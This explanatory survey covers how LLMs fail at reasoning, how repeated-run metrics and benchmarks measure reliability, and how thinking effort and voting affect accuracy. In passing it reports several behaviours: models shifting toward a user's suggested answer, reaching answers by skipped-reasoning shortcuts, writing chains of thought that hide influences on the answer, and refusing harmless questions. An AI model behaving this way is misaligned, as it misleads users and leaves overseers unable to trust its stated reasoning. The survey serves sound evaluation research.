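# Methods for improving reasoning reliability in large language models

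## What reasoning failures are and where they come from

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it first on a large body of text, then on worked examples, tests and human feedback. People use LLMs to answer questions, write software and do mathematics. Much of this work requires reasoning, such as combining several facts, completing a calculation or applying a rule to a new case. Reasoning reliability is how consistently a system reasons to a correct answer, both when a question is repeated and when its wording changes slightly.

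Highly capable AI systems can still be unreliable. In November 2026, AI systems contributed to a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that models from several companies answered incorrectly when asked how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture had no steam.

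### How a model produces an answer

An LLM generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The network takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Older symbolic AI programs contained explicit rules of logic, but an LLM has none. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes an LLM's reasoning as the same next-token loop that produces all its other text.

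The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose the network gives 60% to a token that starts a correct line of working and 30% to one that starts a mistaken line. Two runs (complete attempts at a question or task) can pick different tokens at that point, and everything after builds on that choice. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

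Even then, the outputs of commercial systems vary, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, observes. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes with the traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines published code that removes this source of variation. Repeatable runs are useful for debugging, but the model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

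A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Early users obtained one by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the question. The steps help because the model can use earlier ones when it predicts later ones, which turns a long problem into a series of shorter ones. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers typically train it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

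Agents and vision-language models also appear often in the literature. An agent is a model instance that takes a series of steps, often using tools such as a web browser or interacting with other instances, so an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text.

### What counts as a failure

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. They sort failures into three groups. Fundamental failures come from the architecture and training of LLMs and occur across many tasks. Application-specific limitations occur in one domain where people expect competence. Robustness issues occur when a model seems to perform adequately but fails after a minor change. The survey lists cognitive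 biases under both fundamental failures and robustness issues. Because the groups overlap, they are more useful as questions to ask about an error than as separate categories.

The standard example of a fundamental failure is the "reversal curse". GPT-4 correctly identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify Pfeiffer's son. That observation dates from 2023, and many of the survey's other examples are about as old. In one, a model was told that Alice has four sisters and answered that her brother also has four, failing to count Alice herself. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest models can now solve nearly all simple text puzzles of this kind.

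The tendency behind some of these failures has lasted. Song and colleagues list it as weak inhibitory control, in which a model gives a learned response when the context calls for a different one. Kelly and colleagues found it in about 8% of the wrong answers they collected from 18 current models. In these cases, the model gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose key condition they had altered, or accepted a false premise. In early 2026, models also still often missed unstated physical facts. On the *BrainBench* (2026) trick questions that depended on an implicit physical constraint, the tested models averaged 40% accuracy, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 73%.

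Customer service provides an example of a domain limitation. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5 whose task was to find support tickets that belonged under "returns" but were filed under "other". It retrieved a message from a customer who wanted a refund for something their son had bought without permission, and who mentioned that the package had arrived. A refund on delivered goods means a return, but the agent left the ticket under "other".

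Models released after GPT-5 (2025) show the same kind of gap in other professional work. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), annotators recorded 24 failures for Claude Fable 5. Reasoning failures made up 79% of these, and over half of the reasoning failures did not involve numbers. None of the 24 involved tool use. The gap is widest in vision. On the visual tasks of *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and people scored 96.1%.

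Small changes to a problem can make a model fail at it. In an early example from 2023, a model was told that Jessica is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years, then asked how old Jessica is. It answered correctly, but failed when the experimenters added an irrelevant sentence about the age of Claire's father. The problem persists. In one group of four closely matched spatial puzzles from Kelly and colleagues, 15 of 18 models failed on the same version. That version produced 78 wrong runs out of 108, while the other three together produced only 11.

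### Suggested causes

The most common explanation starts from next-token training, which pushes the network to give high probability to whatever followed in the training text. When a question resembles a famous one, the famous answer is therefore a likely continuation even if a detail has changed. Song and colleagues reproduce a programming test in which the prompt swaps the names of two built-in Python functions. Models continue with code that would be right in ordinary Python but is wrong after the swap.

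The same explanation applies to the reversal curse. Predicting text strictly from left to right teaches the network to get from the son's name to the mother's, but does little to teach it the reverse. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling gaps using context on both sides, does not show the effect. This comparison makes the explanation the best supported of the proposed causes, although BERT also differs from GPT models in other ways.

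Attention is how the network weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In long or complicated contexts, the weight spreads over a lot of material, and older information can crowd out a newer correction. Song and colleagues include the log of a software agent that found the lightgbm library missing, switched to another method, and some steps later went back to lightgbm as if it were available. The log is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, since a poorly designed agent could lose track of its decisions for other reasons.

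Biases in the training data may be a third cause. People anchor on the first figure they hear and respond to how a choice is framed, and a model could learn these habits from the text they write. Some other errors come from how the model receives text. A model that receives words as tokens has no direct access to their letters, which made counting letters surprisingly hard.

Training on rewards can then worsen reasoning failures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers and training moves the model toward the answers they prefer. This process amplifies raters' biases, according to studies reviewed by Song and colleagues. An answer that only looks right may also receive as high a rating as a correct one. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work in which five leading assistants consistently shifted toward whatever answer the user had suggested. Replacing human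 raters with an automatic check of the final answer removes the influence of their preferences, but the check rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation.

These accounts are better at explaining errors after the fact than at predicting them. For example, when a model gives the textbook answer to an altered riddle, next-token training and training data full of the original riddle would explain the error equally well. Song and colleagues describe the analysis of causes as incomplete for several failures, including the inability to combine two facts that a model handles correctly one at a time.

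### Wrong answers, wrong steps and steps that did no work

Wrong answers are the easiest reasoning failures to count, if the answer key is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, and found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically meaningless.

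A correct answer can also rest on wrong steps. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 numbered solutions to 79 of those questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correcting the answer key where necessary. They looked for the first step that committed to a false claim, not counting approaches that were tried and dropped. They found that 83 solutions ended in a wrong answer, 130 were correct and sound, and 24 reached the correct answer despite a false step, which is 16% of all the correct answers. This percentage is uncertain because experts find it hard to agree on such errors. The physicists and a separate AI review agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of cases, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

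Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use a broader definition, counting a correct answer as "hacked" if the model skipped the reasoning that the problem was meant to test, for instance by trying numbers in a quadratic equation until some fitted. Between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct came from shortcuts, depending on the frontier model, and the share rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. These percentages are rough because they come from an AI judge. Measured against expert labels, the judge caught 61% of the shortcuts, and the published figures imply that experts had accepted about a third of the solutions it flagged.

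Whether a shortcut matters depends on the goal. In one of Ren and colleagues' cases, the task was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated their size at around 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This shows little about the model's grasp of number theory, but the answer is certain because a number has only one prime factorization. Another model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" and then checked a guess. For a user who needs dependable answers, the bet is far more worrying than the prime search.

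The remaining case is an unfaithful chain of thought, which is one that did not produce the answer, even if its steps seem sensible. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separates two tests. The first compares the written steps with a correct derivation, which does not distinguish real working from an explanation composed afterwards. The second, stricter test changes a step and checks whether the answer changes with it.

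Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the stricter test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They took correctly answered questions, corrupted one step (for example, by changing a 2 to a 7), removed everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on a general knowledge exam and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The type of corruption also differed between the sets, so Jia and Mu varied type and difficulty independently. Verbal corruptions of the easy mathematics misled the model 6.5% of the time, and numerical corruptions of hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty explains most of the difference. On easy questions, the written steps had little effect on the answer, which makes them a poor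 record of how the model reached it but also protects the answer from a slip in the working.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for larger models. The study trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The probes could predict the final answer long before the written chain revealed it on easy recall questions, but the gap was smaller on hard science questions. This agrees with earlier findings, summarized in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that a chain tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

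Chains can also omit information that influenced the answer. Young planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as an answer the user seemed to favour, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models (whose parameters anyone can download), the chain acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the scoring method.

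A model can give a wrong answer even after correct steps. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them from the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model derived the correct result and then wrote down a different one.

### Where one can intervene

Each of these failures calls for a different remedy. Checking the final answer catches the last kind but misses a false step behind a correct result. Checking the steps helps only to the extent that they contributed to the answer. Anand and colleagues warn that comparisons between remedies can mislead, because a reported gain may come from the prompt, the checker or the structure of one benchmark rather than from better reasoning in general. The available methods act at three points.

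| Point of intervention | What changes | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| When the system answers the question | The computation spent on each answer | Longer chains of thought; a majority vote over several sampled answers; debate, in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own; dividing a task among agents |
| When something checks the answer | Which answers reach the user | Verifiers, meaning programs or models that judge an answer or a step; tools such as code execution; formal proof checkers; abstention, meaning no answer when the chance of error is too high |
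| When developers train the model | The model itself | Rewards from automatic checks, such as known answers or passed tests; feedback on individual steps; training on reworded or reversed examples; practice in tying statements to what an image shows; safety training that preserves reasoning accuracy |

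## Measuring how often reasoning fails, and in what way

Two models can both answer 90% of questions correctly but differ in reliability. One may fail the same tenth of the questions every time, while the other fails a different tenth on each run. The two cases need different remedies and can be distinguished only by running each question several times.

### Scoring repeated runs

Suppose a model attempts a question n times and gets it right c times. Three scores describe the result:

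- pass@1 = c / n. This is ordinary accuracy, the probability that one run is correct.
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). This estimates the probability that at least one of k runs is correct.
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k). This estimates the probability that all k runs are correct.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The last two formulas are calculated over every possible group of k runs from the n runs. They give the share of groups with at least one success and the share with only successes, respectively.

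If a model is right in 5 runs out of 6, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs. Only one run failed, so every group of four contains a success and pass@4 is 1. Five of the 15 groups leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one third.

pass@k suits tasks where something can recognise a correct attempt, such as writing a program that has a good set of tests, while pass^k suits tasks where every run must be correct, such as issuing refunds. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), pass@k neither predicts nor limits a model's performance after further training.

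Published pass^k figures are not always comparable, because a common shortcut raises the observed accuracy to the power k. In the example above, this gives 0.48 instead of 0.33. Over many evaluations, the counting formula gives the true value on average, while the shortcut overestimates it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, uses a shortcut of this kind. It reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, but the model passed all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

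### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam to measure consistency on questions that people find easy. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but keep the same logic and difficulty. The tasks include reordering letters, obeying a formatting rule, counting objects and reading charts, and 316 prompts come with an image. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times without tools.

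The main score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 values of the four prompts in a family. It estimates the probability that 16 runs, four on each prompt, are all correct. This standard is strict, since a model that gets 23 of its 24 runs on a family right scores only one third for that family.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
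| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single run (pass@1), but no model exceeded 92.4% on family pass^4. Small differences in pass@1 became large ones there. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Part of the larger gap came from refusals, which occurred in 1.6% of Opus 5.5's runs and lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points.

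Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right. The split varies a lot between models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pass@4 and pass^4 are only 0.4 points apart, so nearly all of its failures were on prompts it failed every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, they are 31 points apart, so many of its failures were on prompts it got right in other runs.

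Failures also depended on wording. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed run had failures on only one of the four prompts. A model that lacked the skill should have failed several. A test with one wording per task would miss many of these failures.

Most models let the user set how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Kelly and colleagues compared each model's highest tested setting with its low setting. The gains depended heavily on the type of task.

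| Type of task | Families | Average gain in family pass^4, low to highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 2 | 29.7 points |
| Obeying constraints | 13 | 28.5 points |
| Following symbolic rules | 8 | 26.2 points |
| Basic arithmetic | 3 | 19.6 points |
| Spatial reasoning | 17 | 13.1 points |
| Reading text in images | 11 | 5.7 points |
| Identifying colours | 10 | 4.9 points |
| Following arrows and pointers | 11 | 2.0 points |
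| Counting objects | 12 | 1.9 points |

Higher reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. This is likely because a longer chain of thought lets the model recheck a calculation but not recover a detail it misread in the picture.

Even excluding vision tasks, more thinking did not always improve scores. Gemini 4 Neon used about 12 times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at low effort, but its overall score stayed the same within the margin of error. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no thinking, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort, so most of the gain came between no thinking and low effort.

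Visual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts had images. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). These shares are approximate because an AI judge assigned the causes from one failed response per combination of model and prompt. A second AI judge chose the same cause 84% of the time.

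Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs, and they chose the variants in a similar way. The benchmark therefore measures known weak spots, and its failure rates do not show how often models fail on everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the collection ended, which reduces the risk that the selection was unfair to particular models.

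The grader was also a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared each response with a reference answer. In an audit of the answers the grader marked wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 flagged about 3% as possibly right. The audit covered only answers marked wrong, so it gives no estimate of how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

The human comparison is also limited. Four people tried each original question once and got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single run. Nobody measured how consistently people answer all four versions.

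### Reliability of agents

An agent can fail in more ways than a model that answers one question. Even when it reaches the right result, its cost may vary widely from run to run, or it may break a rule along the way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics for them.

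| Dimension | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources | Compare repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the change by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
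| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of harm | Have an AI judge look for violations and rate them |

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

For one task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, and four successes in five runs give only 0.36. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

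The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service cases from τ-bench. Each agent ran every task five times and also received five rewordings of it. In separate trials, the team made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, yet several lost accuracy when the instructions were merely rephrased. Calibration and safety improved noticeably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt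 a task.

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that models will become reliable simply by becoming more capable. They accept that a model that is always right is also consistent, but point out that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. The results of Kelly and colleagues fit both positions. On their simple questions, the difference between pass@4 and pass^4 was 10.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.4 points for the newer and more accurate GPT-6.2 Astra, so consistency came with accuracy near the top of the scale. On longer tasks, accuracy and consistency could still differ widely.

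*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested 11 models on 45 tasks in which an agent completes an audit spreadsheet from a folder of company records. Each model tried every task eight times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of its runs but passed all eight runs on only 44% of the tasks.

Two weaker models in that study had nearly the same accuracy but very different patterns of failure. Kimi K3 passed 29% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 28%. Kimi K3 passed 58% of the tasks at least once but passed no task all eight times. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed only 44% of the tasks at least once but passed 18% all eight times. A user who can check the work and try again might prefer Kimi K3. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the better choice for unattended work on a known set of tasks, provided the user first finds out which tasks it can do.

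*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on chains of software requests, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a value. On the best of five runs, the 19 models scored close together, between 85.4% and 92.3%, but the share of tasks they passed on all five runs ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%.

The same study shows that multiplying the success rates of subtasks can give a badly wrong estimate of reliability on a long task. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual subtasks. If errors were independent, it would complete a chain of 20 only about 35% of the time, but it did so 72.7% of the time. Wan and colleagues say the gap probably arose because a model that handles the early steps in one setting tends to handle the later ones too, and because the grader did not check every intermediate step. Measuring reliability on a long task therefore requires running the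 whole task.

### Running a measurement

Measuring how often reasoning fails starts with deciding what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions and documented evidence. They count abstaining as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, count refusals as failures because every question in their test is harmless and answerable. Either choice can be reasonable, but evaluators have to make it before they see the results. Recording wrong answers, abstentions and technical errors separately lets a reader apply a different rule later.

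Evaluators also have to choose how many times to run each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Accuracy measured from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points, so they could be the result of this variation.

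Repeated runs make small improvements easier to detect. Suppose that with one run per task, each system's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two systems then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a 2-point improvement is indistinguishable from luck. With five runs per task, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.95 points, and a 2-point improvement starts to be distinguishable. This calculation is a simple form of power analysis, which works out how many runs a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

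For a benchmark with a hundred tasks or more, five to eight runs of each task and three or four rewordings are a sensible start, and the studies above used similar numbers. A person should check that each rewording keeps the meaning and difficulty of the original task, as Kelly and colleagues did when they removed families with ambiguous or unfaithful variants.

These runs are too few to show that a system is reliable on any single task. A system that passes five runs out of five could still have a true failure rate of up to 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty runs without a failure lower that limit to 14%, and about 60 lower it to 5%. Anyone who depends on one task should test that task more times.

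Confidence intervals must account for how the data are grouped, because five runs of the same task are not five independent pieces of evidence about tasks in general. The usual solution is a clustered bootstrap, which draws whole tasks or families at random with replacement, keeps all their runs together, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recalculated scores gives the interval. In Wan and colleagues' longest chains, each model had 55 runs from only 11 simulated settings. Treating the runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be. GPT-5.5's score of 72.7% had a 90% interval from 45.5% to 90.9%, and no model was clearly ahead.

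The grader also needs to be tested. Before giving any model the tasks, Wan and colleagues checked that their grader failed an empty submission, passed a reference solution, and failed a version with corrupted evidence. A reviewer who then tried to trick the finished grader still found six errors, including ways to get credit for wrong answers. Automatic checks should therefore be supplemented by a human or AI reviewer who tries to trick the grader, and by an expert who marks a sample of both passes and failures by hand.

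Old results also need checking. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran a benchmark's graders on saved outputs, and some recorded passes now scored zero. They also checked whether the agent had computed its answer, whether its claim of success was true and whether the result held up over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks. Some of the other 65 may still have been correct, because a pass also failed the audit if the grader could not run offline. But results were often unstable, with 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model, changing between pass, partial credit and fail.

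Finally, every comparison between methods needs a matched budget, meaning that each method gets the same amount of computation. Most techniques for improving reliability use more of it, and more computation often helps by itself. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the audit tasks at five effort settings:

| Effort | Runs passed | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.6% | $1.32 |
| Medium | 43.6% | $2.96 |
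| High | 55.0% | $3.97 |
| Extra high | 59.4% | $4.49 |
| Maximum | 71.1% | $8.27 |

A hypothetical new method that uses several agents, each at medium effort, might pass 55% of the tasks at $9 per task. It would score 11 points higher than a single medium-effort run but 16 points lower than a single maximum-effort run, which costs less than the new method.

A fair test compares a method with at least two baselines at the same budget: a single run with more effort, and a majority vote over several independent runs. The report should say whether the budgets are matched by calls or tokens, because one call can be far longer than another. Tokens work well for comparing methods that use the same model, but money or running time is better for comparing models from different companies, because providers count thinking tokens differently. Logging cut-off responses also helps, since a method such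 as debate can score worse only because it overflows the model's context.

### From diagnosis to remedy

Statisticians split error into bias, the part that is the same in every run, and variance, the part that changes between runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies this split to language models and reports variance as a share of total error. A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes each time, and a share of 1 means all its errors are inconsistent.

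*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, includes examples of both inconsistent and consistent failure. On an expense claim, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. The Qwen model could evidently do most of the task, but not reliably, whereas the Doubao model seems to have hit the same obstacle every time.

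A majority vote can reduce the first kind of error if the correct answer is the most common one, but it can't correct a mistake that every run repeats. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) used this difference to study why models answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. It attributed the gaps that shrank under voting to variance. Lowering the temperature was a poor substitute for voting because it made answers more uniform but introduced its own bias.

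The scores give a quick estimate of how much repeated runs could help. A method that picks one of k answers cannot be right when all k are wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed pass@k. On Humanity's First Exam, choosing perfectly among four runs would add only 0.1 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy, but 14.9 points to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's.

When a model fails a task in every run, the remedy is to supply missing information or a suitable tool, use a better model, or have the model abstain. The first step is to check that the task is fair. In APIFlow-Bench, all 19 models failed 18 of the 226 chained tasks in every run. Reference solutions passed, so the tasks were possible, but the grader checked steps that the instructions did not mention. A model that fails six runs out of six may also still be able to do the task, since a model with a true success rate of 39% would fail all six one time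 in 20.

Confidence can also be consistently too high or too low. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied some of the Princeton metrics to coding agents that passed 93% of their runs on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The agents' average stated confidence was 32.1%, so a threshold based on those raw scores would reject a lot of correct work.

| Pattern | What to check first | What to try |
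|---|---|---|
| Right in most runs | Whether the wrong answers differ from one another | A majority vote, or more thinking effort |
| Right in a few runs | Whether a program or person can recognise a correct answer | A verifier that selects among runs, or training that makes the successful approach more common |
| Wrong in every run of one wording | Whether that wording is ambiguous | A clearer prompt, answers combined across wordings, or training on variants |
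| Wrong in every run of every wording | Whether the task and the answer key are sound | New information, a tool, a better model or abstention |

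## Thinking longer and voting over several answers

There are two simple ways to use more computation on a question. The model can write a longer chain of thought before it answers, or it can answer several times, with the most frequent answer taken as final.

### When longer thinking helps

OpenAI offers reasoning effort levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Companies implement effort levels differently. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS learned in training to follow effort keywords, Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning at a limit, and Kimi K3's training penalised runs that went over a token budget. "High" on one model may therefore have little in common with "high" on another.

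More reasoning effort usually raises accuracy. On *Chartography* (2026), a test of reading professional charts, 11 of 12 model families scored higher at an elevated effort setting, with a median gain of 4.5 points. The gain tends to be small when a model is already close to its limit. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses, more effort added 0.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano.

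Some models get worse beyond a certain level of reasoning effort. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max did best at medium. On *CaveBench* (2026), in which models reconstruct a sequence of six physical events, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell by more than half between medium and high effort. The same model improved a lot with more effort on Kelly and colleagues' simple questions.

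| Task | Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| Data analysis | Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Physical event sequences | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| Physical event sequences | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% | 21.5% | 8.0% |
| Simple questions (family pass^4) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.6% | not tested | 56.8% |

Gemini's reasoning chains on the event sequences were only 9% longer at high effort than at medium, so length alone probably doesn't explain the drop. In other cases, performance fell because the model reached a context or step limit. Qwen 3.8 Max has a shorter context window than the other models on Argo-Bench, and longer reasoning filled it sooner. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, more effort helped five of ten models and harmed one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell from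 13.5% to 3.0%. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and hit the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed rounds.

Longer thinking can also make a model more likely to be distracted by irrelevant information. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant mathematics to the question. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little thinking, but 85% to 90% of the time with a lot. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high however long the models thought.

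Gema and colleagues also let each model decide how long to reason, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by reasoning length. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right in about 70% of the answers with the shortest reasoning and 30% of those with the longest. This pattern did not appear when they asked the model to think for longer, so long reasoning may be more a result of confusion than a cause of it.

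### Losing a correct answer

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking in *Thinking Past the Answer*, and distinguish it from verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens. They cut off the reasoning chains of five vision-language models after every step and forced an answer each time. The models abandoned a correct answer on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average.

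That gain cannot be achieved in practice because the stopping rule uses the answer key. The rule also counts a model as correct when it switches between several answers and happens to reach the right one.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the loss more directly. They took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model held the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer. Even a perfect stopping rule would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one, though it would have saved 39% of the tokens. None of the practical rules they tried raised accuracy while saving tokens.

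Their study also explains why published graphs can exaggerate the harm. Many graphs plot accuracy only among the chains still running at each length. Suppose four chains are running and three hold the correct answer. If two of the correct ones finish, the plotted accuracy drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but the average lost 24.4 points because the chains that finished, which were mostly correct, were no longer counted. All the models in the study are small, so these effects may be larger or smaller in frontier models, but the flaw in the graphs applies to any model.

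### Setting a thinking budget

The best setting depends on the model and the task, and finding it takes a test. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, recommends an "effort sweep" on one's own tasks, repeated for each new model. A sweep has four steps:

1. Collect tasks with known answers that resemble real use, including easy ones.
2. Run each task several times at the default level and at the levels above and below it.
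3. For each step up, divide the extra cost by the number of extra correct answers.
4. Stop at the level where the next step costs more than a correct answer is worth.

In the audit tasks from the previous section, for example, moving GPT-6 Astra from low to medium effort cost about $8 for each additional run passed, while moving it from extra high to maximum cost about $32. Higher effort can also fail to improve results. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gained 2.3 points on competition mathematics between medium and extra high effort but lost 0.5 points on a programming benchmark.

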